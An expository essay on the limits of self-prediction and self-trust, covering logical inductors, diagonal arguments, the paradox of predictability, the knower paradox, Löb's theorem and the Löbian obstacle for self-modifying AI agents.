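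The inductor can predict its own credence in χ_n without knowing whether χ_n is true. By the theorem about current prices, it becomes almost certain on day n that the price of χ_n is between 0.79 and 0.81, and it can be just as confident of this the day before. But whether χ_n is true depends on much smaller differences in price. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the unexpected hanging, a version of the surprise examination, since χ_n is true only if the inductor thinks it is not too likely.

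### Trusting a later price

A reasoner can expect no net change in its credence and still seriously distrust its future self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in φ. It is sure that it will later find out whether φ is true and react insanely, adopting a credence of 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected later credence is 0.5, the same as its present one, but it obviously shouldn't trust its future self.

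A reasoner that does trust its future self should satisfy something like this, where ≳ means "at least, or very nearly":

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

If a reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ, it should be at least about 95% confident of φ under that supposition. But this rule gives the wrong result for the friend's claim. If your credence in the claim at 10 will be above 80%, the claim is certainly false, so your credence in it on that supposition should be 0, not 0.8.

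The self-trust theorem avoids the problem by blurring the condition. Let I_n be 0 if P_m(φ_n) is at most p_n and 1 if it is at least p_n + δ_n, with a straight line in between. Let 1(φ_n) be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. For sentences, thresholds p_n and positive margins δ_n that come from efficient procedures,

E_n("1(φ_n) × I_n") ≳ p_n × E_n("I_n").

If we could divide both sides by E_n("I_n"), this would be the simple rule with a blurred threshold. It rules out the insane reasoner. With p = 0.95, that reasoner's later credence passes the threshold only if φ is false, so the left-hand side is 0, while the right-hand side is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

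This self-trust resembles the reflection principle, but an inductor's later prices are by definition results of the same algorithm, so nothing can interfere with them as LSQ might interfere with a person's later beliefs. Self-trust is also weaker than a proof that all one's later conclusions will be true, which Löb's theorem rules out for consistent formal systems of the usual kind.

### One day's prices may be poor

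All these theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the result would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits in one day. The same would be true if someone ruined the prices on the first billion days.

The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about N in particular. Fast tests exist for whether 2^n − 1 is prime, so an efficient program can output the correct answer for each n from 2 upwards. The price on day n of the answer for n must approach 1 as n grows. But N is the single case n = 67, and an inductor could price "N is prime" at 0.99 on day 67 and still satisfy the criterion.

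Early prices may not make sense as probabilities. In an example from the 2016 paper, an inductor on day 17 gives "φ and ψ" a price of 0.12 and ψ alone a price of 0.01, because it hasn't yet learned how "and" works for these sentences. Dividing the first price by the second would give a conditional probability of φ given ψ of 1,200%.

No program can calculate in advance how long we must wait for good prices, either. Suppose one could, so that for every theorem φ and every level below 1, it gave a day after which the price of φ would always be above that level. We could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches together, one for a proof and the other for a day on which the price was lower than the program allowed. If the sentence has no proof, its price settles below 1, as Garrabrant and colleagues show, so the second search would eventually succeed. One of the two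 searches would therefore always give us the answer. But no program can tell theorems of arithmetic from other sentences in every case, so the waiting time is not computable.

The construction is also far too slow to use, because it runs an ever-growing collection of traders and tries sets of prices one by one until it finds a suitable set. It has no way to prioritize questions. An agent that needs to know about N by Friday can put its other work aside and finish the calculation, but this algorithm would keep pricing whatever sentences its traders traded.

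## Why no reasoner can predict all of its own outputs

A logical inductor can estimate its later prices, but it can't predict each of them exactly. A short argument shows that nobody can build a predictor that answers, correctly and in time, every yes-or-no question about what any program will output. If such a predictor existed, a reasoner that was itself a program could use it to find out in advance every answer it would ever give.

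### A program that does the opposite

Suppose someone has built the predictor. We give it the text of a program and the input that the program will receive, and it tells us whether the program will output "yes". We can then write a new program, Defy, which takes the text of any program x as its input and follows these steps:

1. Ask the predictor whether x will output "yes" when x receives its own text as input.
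2. If the predictor answers "yes", output "no".
3. If the predictor answers "no", output "yes".

This causes no contradiction when x is another program. If x outputs "yes" whatever its input, the predictor answers "yes" and Defy outputs "no". But when we run Defy on its own text, the predictor has to determine whether Defy will output "yes" on that same input. If the predictor answers "yes", Defy outputs "no", and if the predictor answers "no", Defy outputs "yes". The predictor is wrong either way, so it doesn't answer every question correctly.

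This is a diagonal argument, like the proof of Cantor's theorem. It works however clever or fast the predictor is, because Defy gives its output only after the predictor has answered. But each version of Defy contains one particular predictor and defeats only that one. Anyone who finds out that this predictor answers "no" can correctly predict that Defy will output "yes".

The predictor also has to answer in time. Suppose Defy allows it a million steps and outputs "yes" if the predictor hasn't answered by then. We can find out what this version of Defy outputs by running it for slightly more than a million steps. A slow predictor could do the same and be right, but its answer would come after the output it was supposed to predict.

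A similar proof applies to Alan Turing's halting problem. Some programs stop and output a result, while others run forever, such as a program that tries to print the last digit of π (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Turing asked whether any procedure could determine, for every program, whether it will stop, and he proved that none can. We can adapt Defy to this problem by making it run forever if the procedure answers that it will stop, and stop if the procedure answers that it will run forever.

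The halting problem, however, has no deadline. We can find out what a program does in its first trillion steps by running it for that long, but if it hasn't stopped by then, it might still stop later. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, gives the example of simulating an immortal person to find out whether he will ever say the word "abibliophobia". If he never says it, the simulation will run forever without settling the question. An agent that wants to know what it will answer on Friday doesn't have this problem, because it only has to predict up to a fixed time. But it could still face a question like the one the predictor can't answer correctly.

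### Simulating oneself

Even a program that defies nobody can't find out its output early by simulating itself step by step. Suppose that it takes T steps to produce an output, and that it does so by simulating all T steps and then printing the result. If it needs at least one step to simulate each step and at least one more to print, then

T ≥ T + 1,

which is impossible.

Syrakos argues that memory is an obstacle too. If a computer could predict its own complete state at twice the speed at which it runs, then after 5 seconds it would have predicted its state at 10 seconds. That state would include a prediction of its state at 20 seconds, which would include a prediction of its state at 40 seconds, and so on. After 5 seconds, the computer would therefore have to fit its entire infinite future in a finite memory.

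This isn't quite a contradiction. A computer with finite memory and no outside input has only finitely many possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and then repeat itself. A finite description can therefore cover its whole future. A program can also predict some of its outputs without simulating every step. For example, if its last instruction is to print "yes" at noon, it can report this at nine.

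The physicist Seth Lloyd used the amount of computation that self-simulation requires to explain why people think they are free. In his view, the only sure way to find out what you will decide is to go through the process of deciding. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, replies that a method requiring less computation would make no difference, because you could use its result to decide otherwise. The two obstacles are independent. A shortcut can reduce the computation needed for self-prediction, but it can't give the predictor inside Defy a correct answer.

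### Popper's scientific predictor

Popper published his formal argument about self-prediction, which his short argument against historicism leaves out, in two papers in 1950, and developed it in *The Open Universe*. His target was scientific determinism, the view that scientific methods could in principle predict every event as precisely as we like. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, lists what Popper required of a predictor that could do this:

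- It knows all the universal laws of physics.
- It can do all the relevant calculations in mathematics and logic.
- It is a physical thing.
- It is part of the physical system that it predicts.

In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces and positions in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. Popper's last two requirements put this intelligence inside the world, so it must also predict its own activity.

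*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) finds three arguments in Popper's 1950 papers. One is essentially that a physical predictor cannot describe its own describing, and another is essentially that it cannot contain enough information about itself. The third uses Gödel's theorem, which implies that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose someone will ask a computer on Friday whether all the information it then has is consistent. Popper suggested that the computer can't predict on Thursday whether it will be able to answer.

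Rummens and Cuypers reply that we could build a better predictor, a computer that responds to every mathematical question with an error message. It can easily predict that it will produce this message. This is a good reply if we only want to know whether computers can predict physical events. It helps less with future knowledge, because this computer would never find out whether N is prime.

According to Takács, Popper thought the impossibility of self-prediction suggested that the universe as a whole is indeterministic, even in classical physics. That doesn't follow if determinism means only that the laws and the state of the universe at one time fix its state at every later time. Defy is deterministic in this sense, because its text and input fix its output, given the predictor it contains.

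Ismael gives a separate reason why determinism doesn't guarantee a predictor like Popper's. Nothing travels faster than light, so some events that will affect tomorrow are too far away to have affected anything a predictor can observe today. A predictor with unlimited computing power could still lack the information it needs. This is a serious obstacle to predicting everything, but the predictor inside Defy would fail even if it had all the information in the universe.

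### Wolpert's two computers

In *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, Wolpert proves a limit on every physical computer, including any that are infinitely fast or more powerful than a Turing machine. He starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe. A question, such as "Will this bulb be on at noon?", is a rule that gives an answer for each history. A computer is anything for which we can treat one feature of the history as an input and another as an output. The output specifies both a question and an answer.

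One computer can predict another if, for every yes-or-no question about the second computer's answer, some input to the first guarantees that it will answer correctly. This standard is very generous, because the input may contain the correct answer, and the first computer's answer counts as correct even if it misidentifies the question.

Wolpert proves that two computers cannot both predict each other, provided that any input to one can occur together with any input to the other. Suppose that they could. We give the first computer an input that makes its answer x₁ match the second computer's answer x₂. We give the second an input that makes its answer the opposite of the first's. If we write "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, then

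x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = 1 − x₁.

No pair of answers satisfies both equations. The proof needs the condition about inputs because otherwise these two inputs might never occur together. It applies even if the computers are physically isolated from each other.

To get a result about a single computer, Wolpert assumes that the universe could contain a copy of it. He considers this assumption safe for any computer that people could build. If the computer could predict everything, it and its copy could predict each other, which is impossible. In *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II*, Wolpert also proves, without assuming a copy, that no computer can predict itself. For example, it can't correctly answer whether its own answer will be "no".

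In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong even if the universe is a giant clock. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) notes that the limits apply even if the universe has finitely many possible states. The halting problem, by contrast, depends on programs that can run forever.

These two computers cannot both take every yes-or-no question about each other's output. Suppose the second computer can take four questions. Its output specifies which question it is answering, so it has at least four possible outputs, and there are at least 2⁴ = 16 yes-or-no questions about which output it will produce. If the first computer can take all of these, it has at least 16 possible outputs, and there are at least 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such questions about it, but the second computer can take only four. Wolpert uses Cantor's theorem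 to extend this argument to infinite sets of questions. In the proof about mutual prediction, he therefore considers only questions about the other computer's answer, not about which question it is answering.

These theorems still allow a lot of prediction. Wolpert describes one computer that can predict another, and a third that can predict both. The theorems also don't show that a computer must get any particular ordinary question about coins, weather or prime numbers wrong. Wolpert infers that human intelligence is "*guaranteed* to be wrong sometimes", but this is too strong, because the computers in his model always give an answer and a person can decline to answer.

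### Why a revealed prediction fails

Philosophers have debated a physical version of Defy since the 1960s. In the version Takács describes, a box has a red bulb and a blue bulb, and only one will be on at noon. At 11:59 a predictor has to press a red or a blue button to show which bulb it expects. A simple circuit then turns on the other one. Even if the predictor knows every law of physics and exactly how the circuit works, it will press the wrong button. In 1965 Michael Scriven concluded from a similar puzzle that there is an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. But Rummens and Cuypers point out that ordinary electronics can defy a prediction just as well as a person can.

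Rummens and Cuypers think the problem arises because the prediction is an event in the world it is about. Let P be the prediction and A the later action. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the initial state already fix both. For the prediction to be correct, we also need P = A, and nothing guarantees that the two will match. If the system learns the prediction and does the opposite, then A = not-P, so a correct prediction would require

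P = not-P.

An observer outside the universe wouldn't have this problem, because the universe's laws wouldn't determine its prediction. It could work out which button the predictor will press and which bulb will then come on.

Takács interprets this account as setting three necessary conditions: the predictor is part of the world, someone reveals its prediction, and the system defies it. But Rummens and Cuypers allow that nobody has to reveal the prediction if the system can calculate it for itself.

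A faster predictor would do no better. Even if it foresaw that the circuit would reverse its first answer, and so switched to the other colour, the circuit would reverse that answer too. It could answer too late for the circuit to react, but that would hardly be a prediction.

The predictor may still know what will happen. If it presses red whenever it can't find a correct answer, it can work out that the blue bulb will come on. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) notes that a predictor could store a correct prediction like this in its memory but couldn't reveal it without making it false. The box therefore limits what the predictor can output, not what it can know. To prevent the predictor from knowing the outcome, the circuit would have to respond to the predictor's memory instead of the buttons.

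Takács reports Victor Gijsbers's view that the paradox can arise even if the predictor is outside the world and reveals nothing. Suppose a device runs the predictor's algorithm to predict what the device itself will do, then does the opposite. Any predictor that uses that algorithm will be wrong about the device. Gijsbers argues that all cases of the paradox come from the undecidability that Turing discovered.

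Rummens replies that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but artificial, and that other cases involve no undecidability. An outside predictor could also switch to a different algorithm, and the device could not detect the switch. Rummens seems right about the box, because it can receive only two signals and anyone can work out what it will do after each. Gijsbers's device is more like Defy, which runs the predictor itself.

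Syrakos doubts that there is a paradox. He imagines a row of falling dominoes and asks someone to predict whether the last one will fall. The person has to record the prediction by putting a heavy block in one of two slots. In the "it will fall" slot, the block holds the domino up, and in the "it will stand" slot, it is out of the domino's way. For the prediction to be correct, the domino would have to fall while supported or stand while unsupported. Syrakos concludes that nobody can make a prediction while also acting to falsify it, and that this is unsurprising and reveals nothing about determinism.

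He is right about determinism, but the point still matters for a reasoner that claims to predict all of its own outputs, because those outputs include its predictions. If someone asks it whether its next answer will be "no", it faces an impossible task like the one with the dominoes, yet its claim implies that it can succeed.

Takács's decisive case is a predictor that predicts itself. Peter's brain is deterministic, and he uses a computer to calculate his future decision from complete information about his brain, his surroundings and the laws of nature. Learning the result changes his brain in a way the calculation did not allow for, so the prediction may no longer be correct. If he repeats the calculation with the new information, learning the new result changes his brain again. Takács concludes that Peter can never know his own decision in advance.

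But a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If he reads that he will vote for the party he has always supported, he will probably still vote for it. The computer could also look for a prediction that stays correct after Peter reads it. Takács's argument shows that some predictions will fail once Peter learns them, but not that all of them will.

### Four ways to depend on a prediction

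Suppose that a question has two possible outcomes and the reasoner has to predict one of them. The prediction can affect the outcome in only four ways, if we count having no effect:

| How the outcome depends on the prediction | After predicting "yes" | After predicting "no" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Yes | Yes | "Yes" |
| Always "no" | No | No | "No" |
| Agreement | Yes | No | Both |
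| Reversal | No | Yes | Neither |

Only reversal leaves no correct prediction. Defy, the dominoes and the box with the bulbs are cases of reversal. An eclipse is a case of "always yes" or "always no", since astronomers' forecasts have no noticeable effect on the moon.

Rummens and Cuypers discuss a case of agreement, a "fatalist" mechanism that does whatever someone predicts, but they consider it exceptional. They think that when an action depends on its own prediction, there will generally be no correct one. The table doesn't support this, and neither do questions with more outcomes. If there are n outcomes, there are nⁿ ways for the outcome to depend on the prediction. In (n − 1)ⁿ of these, every prediction leads to a different outcome from the one predicted. The proportion with no correct prediction is therefore

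(1 − 1/n)ⁿ,

which is 25% for two outcomes, about 30% for three, and never more than about 37%. This doesn't tell us how common each kind of case is in practice, but it does show that dependence alone is not enough to rule out a correct prediction.

Alvin Goldman suggested that there could be a deterministic universe in which someone reads a complete and accurate book about their own life without falsifying any of its predictions. Rummens and Cuypers accept that this is possible but think it would be a strange coincidence, because the book's author would have to avoid every prediction that the person would falsify after reading it.

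In cases of agreement, the reasoner can be correct without evidence for its prediction. Ismael imagines asking an oracle, "Is the answer that you are about to display 'yes'?" The oracle will be correct whether it displays "yes" or "no", so it can choose either. Ismael thinks decisions are similar. When you ask yourself what you will decide, any decision you make is a correct answer. So people can sometimes know their future actions by deciding on them in advance. For example, an agent can make sure it spends Friday morning on the calculation, but it can't decide whether N will turn out to be prime.

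### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Many forecasts are about quantities, and people often respond to them gradually. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a published forecast can still be right even if people react to it. Herbert Simon proved a similar result about election forecasts the same year.

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast x of a candidate's share of the vote, and the candidate then gets a share f(x), which may depend on the forecast. Both are between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if f(x) = x. If f is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote, at least one correct forecast exists. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, so it must equal 0 for some x from 0 to 1.

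For example, suppose that the candidate's supporters are less likely to vote when they expect an easy win, and that

f(x) = 0.65 − 0.25x.

If the pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, the candidate gets only 50%. But if the pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 0.65 − 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.52, as forecast. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues also used to find a logical inductor's prices.

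Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose that the candidate gets 40% of the vote after any forecast of at least 50%, and 60% after any lower forecast. Every forecast is then wrong. The claim about the brain scanner has a similar jump from true to false when a person's credence reaches 80%.

The pollster also can't learn from the proof how voters will respond, and finding this out may be the hardest part. A correct forecast exists, but the pollster may not be able to identify it.

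### Do beliefs defy forecasts?

An agent that forecasts its own beliefs is rarely in the same position as the predictor with the box. Predicting "heads" on Thursday won't change what the agent sees under the cup on Friday, so either "heads" or "tails" is the correct prediction. The same goes for N. The diagonal argument is not the reason the agent can't yet tell which predictions are correct.

Some beliefs depend on forecasts about them, and often the forecast helps to make itself true. A student who expects to understand a proof by Friday may keep working on it and come to understand it. A student who expects to fail may give up and therefore not understand it.

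A forecast can also correct the belief it is about. Suppose someone Lucas trusted had told him, "Next year you will still wrongly believe that 2^89 − 1 is composite." Lucas would have learned from this that the number is prime, so the forecast would have been false. This would not have been a case of reversal, because he would also have learned of his mistake from the opposite forecast, "By next year you will have given up your false belief that 2^89 − 1 is composite", which would have been correct.

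Reversal requires a belief to go against whichever forecast the agent hears. People can defy forecasts about their actions much more easily than forecasts about their beliefs. In an example from Takács, someone whose friend predicts they will order paella can order something else to prove the friend wrong. But someone who is told they will believe the coin landed heads can't decide to believe it landed tails while looking at heads.

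Questions about the reasoner's own answers are an exception. Ismael also considers asking the oracle, "Is the answer that you are about to display 'no'?" Either answer would be wrong, because displaying "yes" makes "no" the correct answer, and displaying "no" makes "yes" the correct answer. The question itself produces this reversal, so the oracle doesn't have to be stubborn. If the oracle leaves the display blank, it makes no mistake. It can even know that it will not display "no", as long as it doesn't report this on the display.

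## Can a reasoner know that its future conclusions will be true?

An agent that cannot foresee all of its answers might still hope to know something general about them. On Thursday, it might want to know this:

"Whatever I conclude on Friday about N will be true."

In ordinary epistemic logic, the agent knows that whatever it knows on Friday will be true, because K(○Kφ → ○φ) is a theorem for every φ. This looks like factivity applied to oneself, and the agent doesn't have to predict its conclusion to know it.

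Knowledge is factive, meaning that whatever a reasoner comes to know will be true, but this is little help in deciding which conclusions to rely on. Édouard Lucas could have been sure that whatever he came to know about 2^89 − 1 would be true, and he still wrongly concluded that the number was composite. To rely on its future conclusions, a reasoner needs a guarantee that its method of reaching them, such as proof from certain axioms, is reliable. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that a consistent reasoner that uses such a proof method cannot prove that the method is reliable. Even factivity leads to a contradiction if the reasoner can express enough about its own knowledge.

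### The paradox of the knower

David Kaplan and Richard Montague discovered this contradiction in 1960 while studying the surprise examination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they claimed that the number of possible test days could be reduced to zero, which leaves only a sentence about itself. Call it D:

D: "The agent knows that D is false."

The argument assumes that everything the agent knows is true, that the agent knows this principle holds for "D is false", and that the agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows.

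1. If the agent knows that D is false, then D is false. This is factivity.
2. If D is true, then the agent knows that D is false. This is what D means.
3. So if D is true, D is false. Therefore, D is false.
4. The agent knows line 1, and line 3 follows from it by logic and the definition of D. So the agent knows that D is false.
5. But that is exactly what D means, so D is true.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so at least one assumption must be wrong, unless there is something wrong with D itself.

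A simpler version uses the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". If someone knew it, it would be true, and then nobody would know it. So nobody knows it, which makes it true. But we seem to have just proved it, and people normally know what they have proved.

A sceptic who denies that anyone knows anything can avoid the contradiction about D. But this simpler sentence would then be true, and the sceptic would have to explain why proving it doesn't give us knowledge. The encyclopedia points out that proof does not always give knowledge. A student may write down a valid proof after guessing that one of the steps is correct. Brouwer came to reject his own proof of the theorem about continuous rules because he had philosophical doubts about its methods. However, these examples don't explain why someone who understands every step of a short argument, and has no such doubts, would fail to know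 its conclusion.

### Operators and predicates

In ordinary epistemic logic, K is an operator that attaches directly to a sentence to make a longer one. If D were the sentence K¬D, it would have to contain itself and two more symbols, which no finite sentence can do. No other sentence can play D's role either, because all three assumptions hold in the models of the covered coin, and those models contain no contradiction.

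A predicate, by contrast, attaches to the *name* of a sentence, as in "The agent knows sentence 12". A sentence can be about itself without containing itself if it describes how to construct itself. Quine found a way to do this in English, which we can adapt to D:

A sentence can use quotation to say of itself that the agent knows it to be false, as in this example: "preceded by its own quotation is a sentence the agent knows to be false" preceded by its own quotation is a sentence the agent knows to be false.

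If we follow the instructions and put the quotation in front of the phrase, we get the whole sentence again. Gödel showed how to do the same in arithmetic by using numbers as names for sentences. For any predicate B, there is a sentence G such that the system proves

G ↔ B(the number of G).

We get D by taking B to mean "the agent knows the negation of the sentence with this number".

In 1963 Montague proved a similar result about necessity. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes both results as generalisations of Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Many philosophers concluded that knowledge and necessity must be operators.

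Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* (1993) that this is only part of the explanation. Other logicians had already constructed knowledge-like predicates that avoid the paradox because the language can express less with them, while Grim constructed operators that lead to it. His system codes each formula with another formula instead of a number, and its language can describe the operation that produces self-reference. Without a knowledge operator, the system is consistent if a weak form of arithmetic is, but adding a knowledge operator that satisfies the usual assumptions produces the contradiction.

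The difference therefore depends on what the agent can express, not on whether K is grammatically an operator or a predicate. An agent that cannot express certain statements about its own knowledge can avoid the paradox. This is a serious restriction for a program that can read its own code and reason about what it will do.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose the agent accepts a conclusion only when it has a proof in some system T, such as Peano arithmetic. Let □φ mean "there is a proof of φ in T". Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so arithmetic can describe them, and □φ is itself a sentence in the language of T. The agent would like to prove □φ → φ, which means that if it ever proves φ, φ is true.

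In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed what this would involve:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". In symbols, T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Suppose that T also proves □φ → φ. Then T can prove each of these lines:

1. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). A proof of ψ can be turned into a proof of the equivalent sentence.
2. □ψ → □□ψ. If there is a proof of ψ, T can check it and prove that it exists.
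3. □ψ → □φ. The proofs in lines 1 and 2 together give a proof of φ.
4. □ψ → φ. This follows from line 3 and the assumption □φ → φ.
5. ψ. It is equivalent to line 4.
6. □ψ. T has just proved ψ, so it can prove that a proof exists.
7. φ. This follows from lines 4 and 6.

Let φ be "N is prime". If T could prove "if T proves that N is prime, then N is prime", it could also prove that N is prime. T would then be inconsistent, because it can also prove that N is composite. But T can prove "if T proves that N is composite, then N is composite", because it can prove that N is composite.

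So the agent can prove that a future proof of φ would be reliable only if it can already prove φ. This is more surprising than the result about predicting an answer, where the agent knows that it will come to know a particular fact, such as that the coin landed heads. Here the agent has shown only that a proof of φ would be correct, not that it will find one, and this is still enough for it to prove φ.

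If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem also rules out general trust, because an agent that could prove □φ → φ for every φ could prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

A deadline is only of limited help. On Thursday, the agent could check that the conclusion of every possible proof of up to a thousand characters follows from its axioms. It would then know that any proof within that limit it finds on Friday will be reliable, but only because it has already checked them all. Löb's theorem also has a version for reasoners with limited time and memory.

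### Trust that does not rest on a proof in T

Löb's theorem does not imply that anything is wrong with T. Everything T proves may be true, and someone who uses a stronger system may be able to prove this. The agent may also have other reasons to trust T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel thought that people could know that arithmetic is consistent without proving it.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas went further and argued that people are not computers, because a human being could have consistent and complete knowledge of arithmetic and no computer can. Critics such as David Lewis replied that people have their own versions of the sentences that Gödel constructed for formal systems. The critics seem right that trusting T doesn't free a person from the problem. If we add the person's reasons for trusting T to T's axioms, we get a stronger system, but Löb's theorem applies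 to that system too, so the person still has no proof that all their own reasoning is reliable.

### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem became important in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, because a program that can rewrite itself has to decide whether to trust the new version. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) model agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

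The agent would not need general trust if it could work out everything its successor would do. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), consider successors that may be far more intelligent than the agent that builds them. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, states the "Vingean principle" that an agent that could predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. This is too strong if it applies to each action separately, since a beginner can predict a chess master's next move when only one move is legal. But a beginner who could predict all the master's moves could play as well as the master.

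People often trust their future choices without predicting them. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of someone who plans a driving route through a new city but doesn't plan each step they will take there. They explain that standard decision theory cannot represent this kind of trust, because a logically omniscient agent that knows its future choices will be the best ones can work out what those choices are.

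*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how the Löbian obstacle arises in a simple design. An agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives but may be unreliable. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof in T that the suggested action has at least as high an expected value as the default. If everything T proves is true, this agent always does at least as well as its default.

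Now suppose the component suggests replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, whose default is at least as good. The agent can try to justify this as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that it will either take its default action or accept a suggestion that comes with a valid proof in T.
2. If it takes its default action, it does as well as its default.
3. If it accepts a suggestion, T proves that the suggested action is at least as good as the default.
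4. Whatever T proves is true, so the suggested action really is at least as good.

The programmers could have used the same argument to justify building the original agent, but the agent has to prove line 4 in T. If T proved line 4 for every action the successor might take, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every action, even a disastrous one, is at least as good as the successor's default. If T is ordinary set theory, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, the agent cannot prove line 4 and so cannot approve the successor in this way.

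Fallenstein and Soares find the same problem in Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that doing so is better than carrying on. The machine cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that carrying on would lead it to derive a contradiction, use the contradiction to "prove" that some arbitrary plan is good, and by luck pick the best plan. So it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

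### Leaving it until later

One might try to solve the problem by simply giving the agent an axiom that its future self's proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem shows that this would make T inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares describe a bad decision that it would allow. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons:

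"If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed later. Either way, it will be pressed, so I can wait."

In the procrastination paradox, the agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. Each decision to wait relies on a later decision being sound, which in turn relies on an even later one.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory without such an axiom cannot justify waiting in this way, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle is therefore an advantage here. A good solution must let the agent trust a sound successor but not an endless series of successors that never do the task.

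### Weaker systems and narrower trust

One solution is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor using T₆ will reason reliably. The systems are consistent if a standard but stronger assumption about infinite sets is consistent with set theory. But each new successor needs a weaker system than the last, so after seven rewrites the agents reach T₀ and can't use this argument again. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone the problem. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that the restriction to weaker systems would also hinder a person who wants to build a more capable reasoner.

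A second solution is for the agent to trust its successor only about sentences stating that something checkable holds at every time, such as "for every t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t". Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of systems that prove only truths, in which each system can prove that the next is reliable about such sentences. An agent can use this sequence to justify rewriting itself any number of times, but not to justify waiting to press the button, because "someone will press the button eventually" is not a sentence of this kind.

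The agent still has to adopt a different system at each step. It cannot fully trust an exact copy of itself, which causes problems even when it isn't building anything smarter. For example, it may be unable to rely on its own past conclusions. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a research workshop, describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem φ and writes it in a notebook. A week later, the agent reads the note and can infer that it once proved φ. But if it uses the same system as before, it cannot get from "I proved φ" to φ without finding the proof again.

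Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should act on "I proved φ" as if it had proved φ, without adding □φ → φ to its axioms. This handles the notebook case, but according to the workshop summary, it does not let the agent approve a successor whose choices it cannot foresee. It also doesn't let the agent save time by reusing a decision that an exact copy of itself has already made.

A commenter on the summary thinks the agent should not always copy such decisions. Suppose someone who can predict the agent tells it that it will soon take a certain action. If the agent reasons that it only takes actions it has proved to be safe, it will conclude that this action is safe and take it. The prediction would then be correct whatever the action was, and nobody would have checked whether it was safe. The summary now specifies that the copy must have made the decision for itself. This requirement seems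 right, since trusting another reasoner's conclusion makes sense only if some reasoner has worked it out.

### Trust based on probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities. A reasoner might therefore be able to give its future conclusions high credence without proving that they will all be true. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors is a result of this kind that holds in the long run. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox arises in almost the same form for a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

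Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, proved some basic results about agents that choose actions by their expected value. They say an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. In their simplest theorem, the agent chooses a complete plan at the start, with a response to everything it might observe. If success depends only on how the agent behaves, it gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it could have included the same behaviour in the plan. But this agent already knows what it will do in every situation, so the theorem doesn't cover trust in choices the agent can't predict.

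In another theorem, the agent chooses each response separately. It knows that its later choice will be the one with the highest expected value, but it need not know which choice that will be. The theorem shows that under certain assumptions the agent still has no reason to rewrite itself. This is much closer to the trust the agent wanted on Thursday, but the assumptions are strong:

- Each act of self-modification can change only one response, and cannot cause further modifications.
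- The agent's choices at different times must not work against each other. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that will choose a red or green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red now and miss the larger prize.
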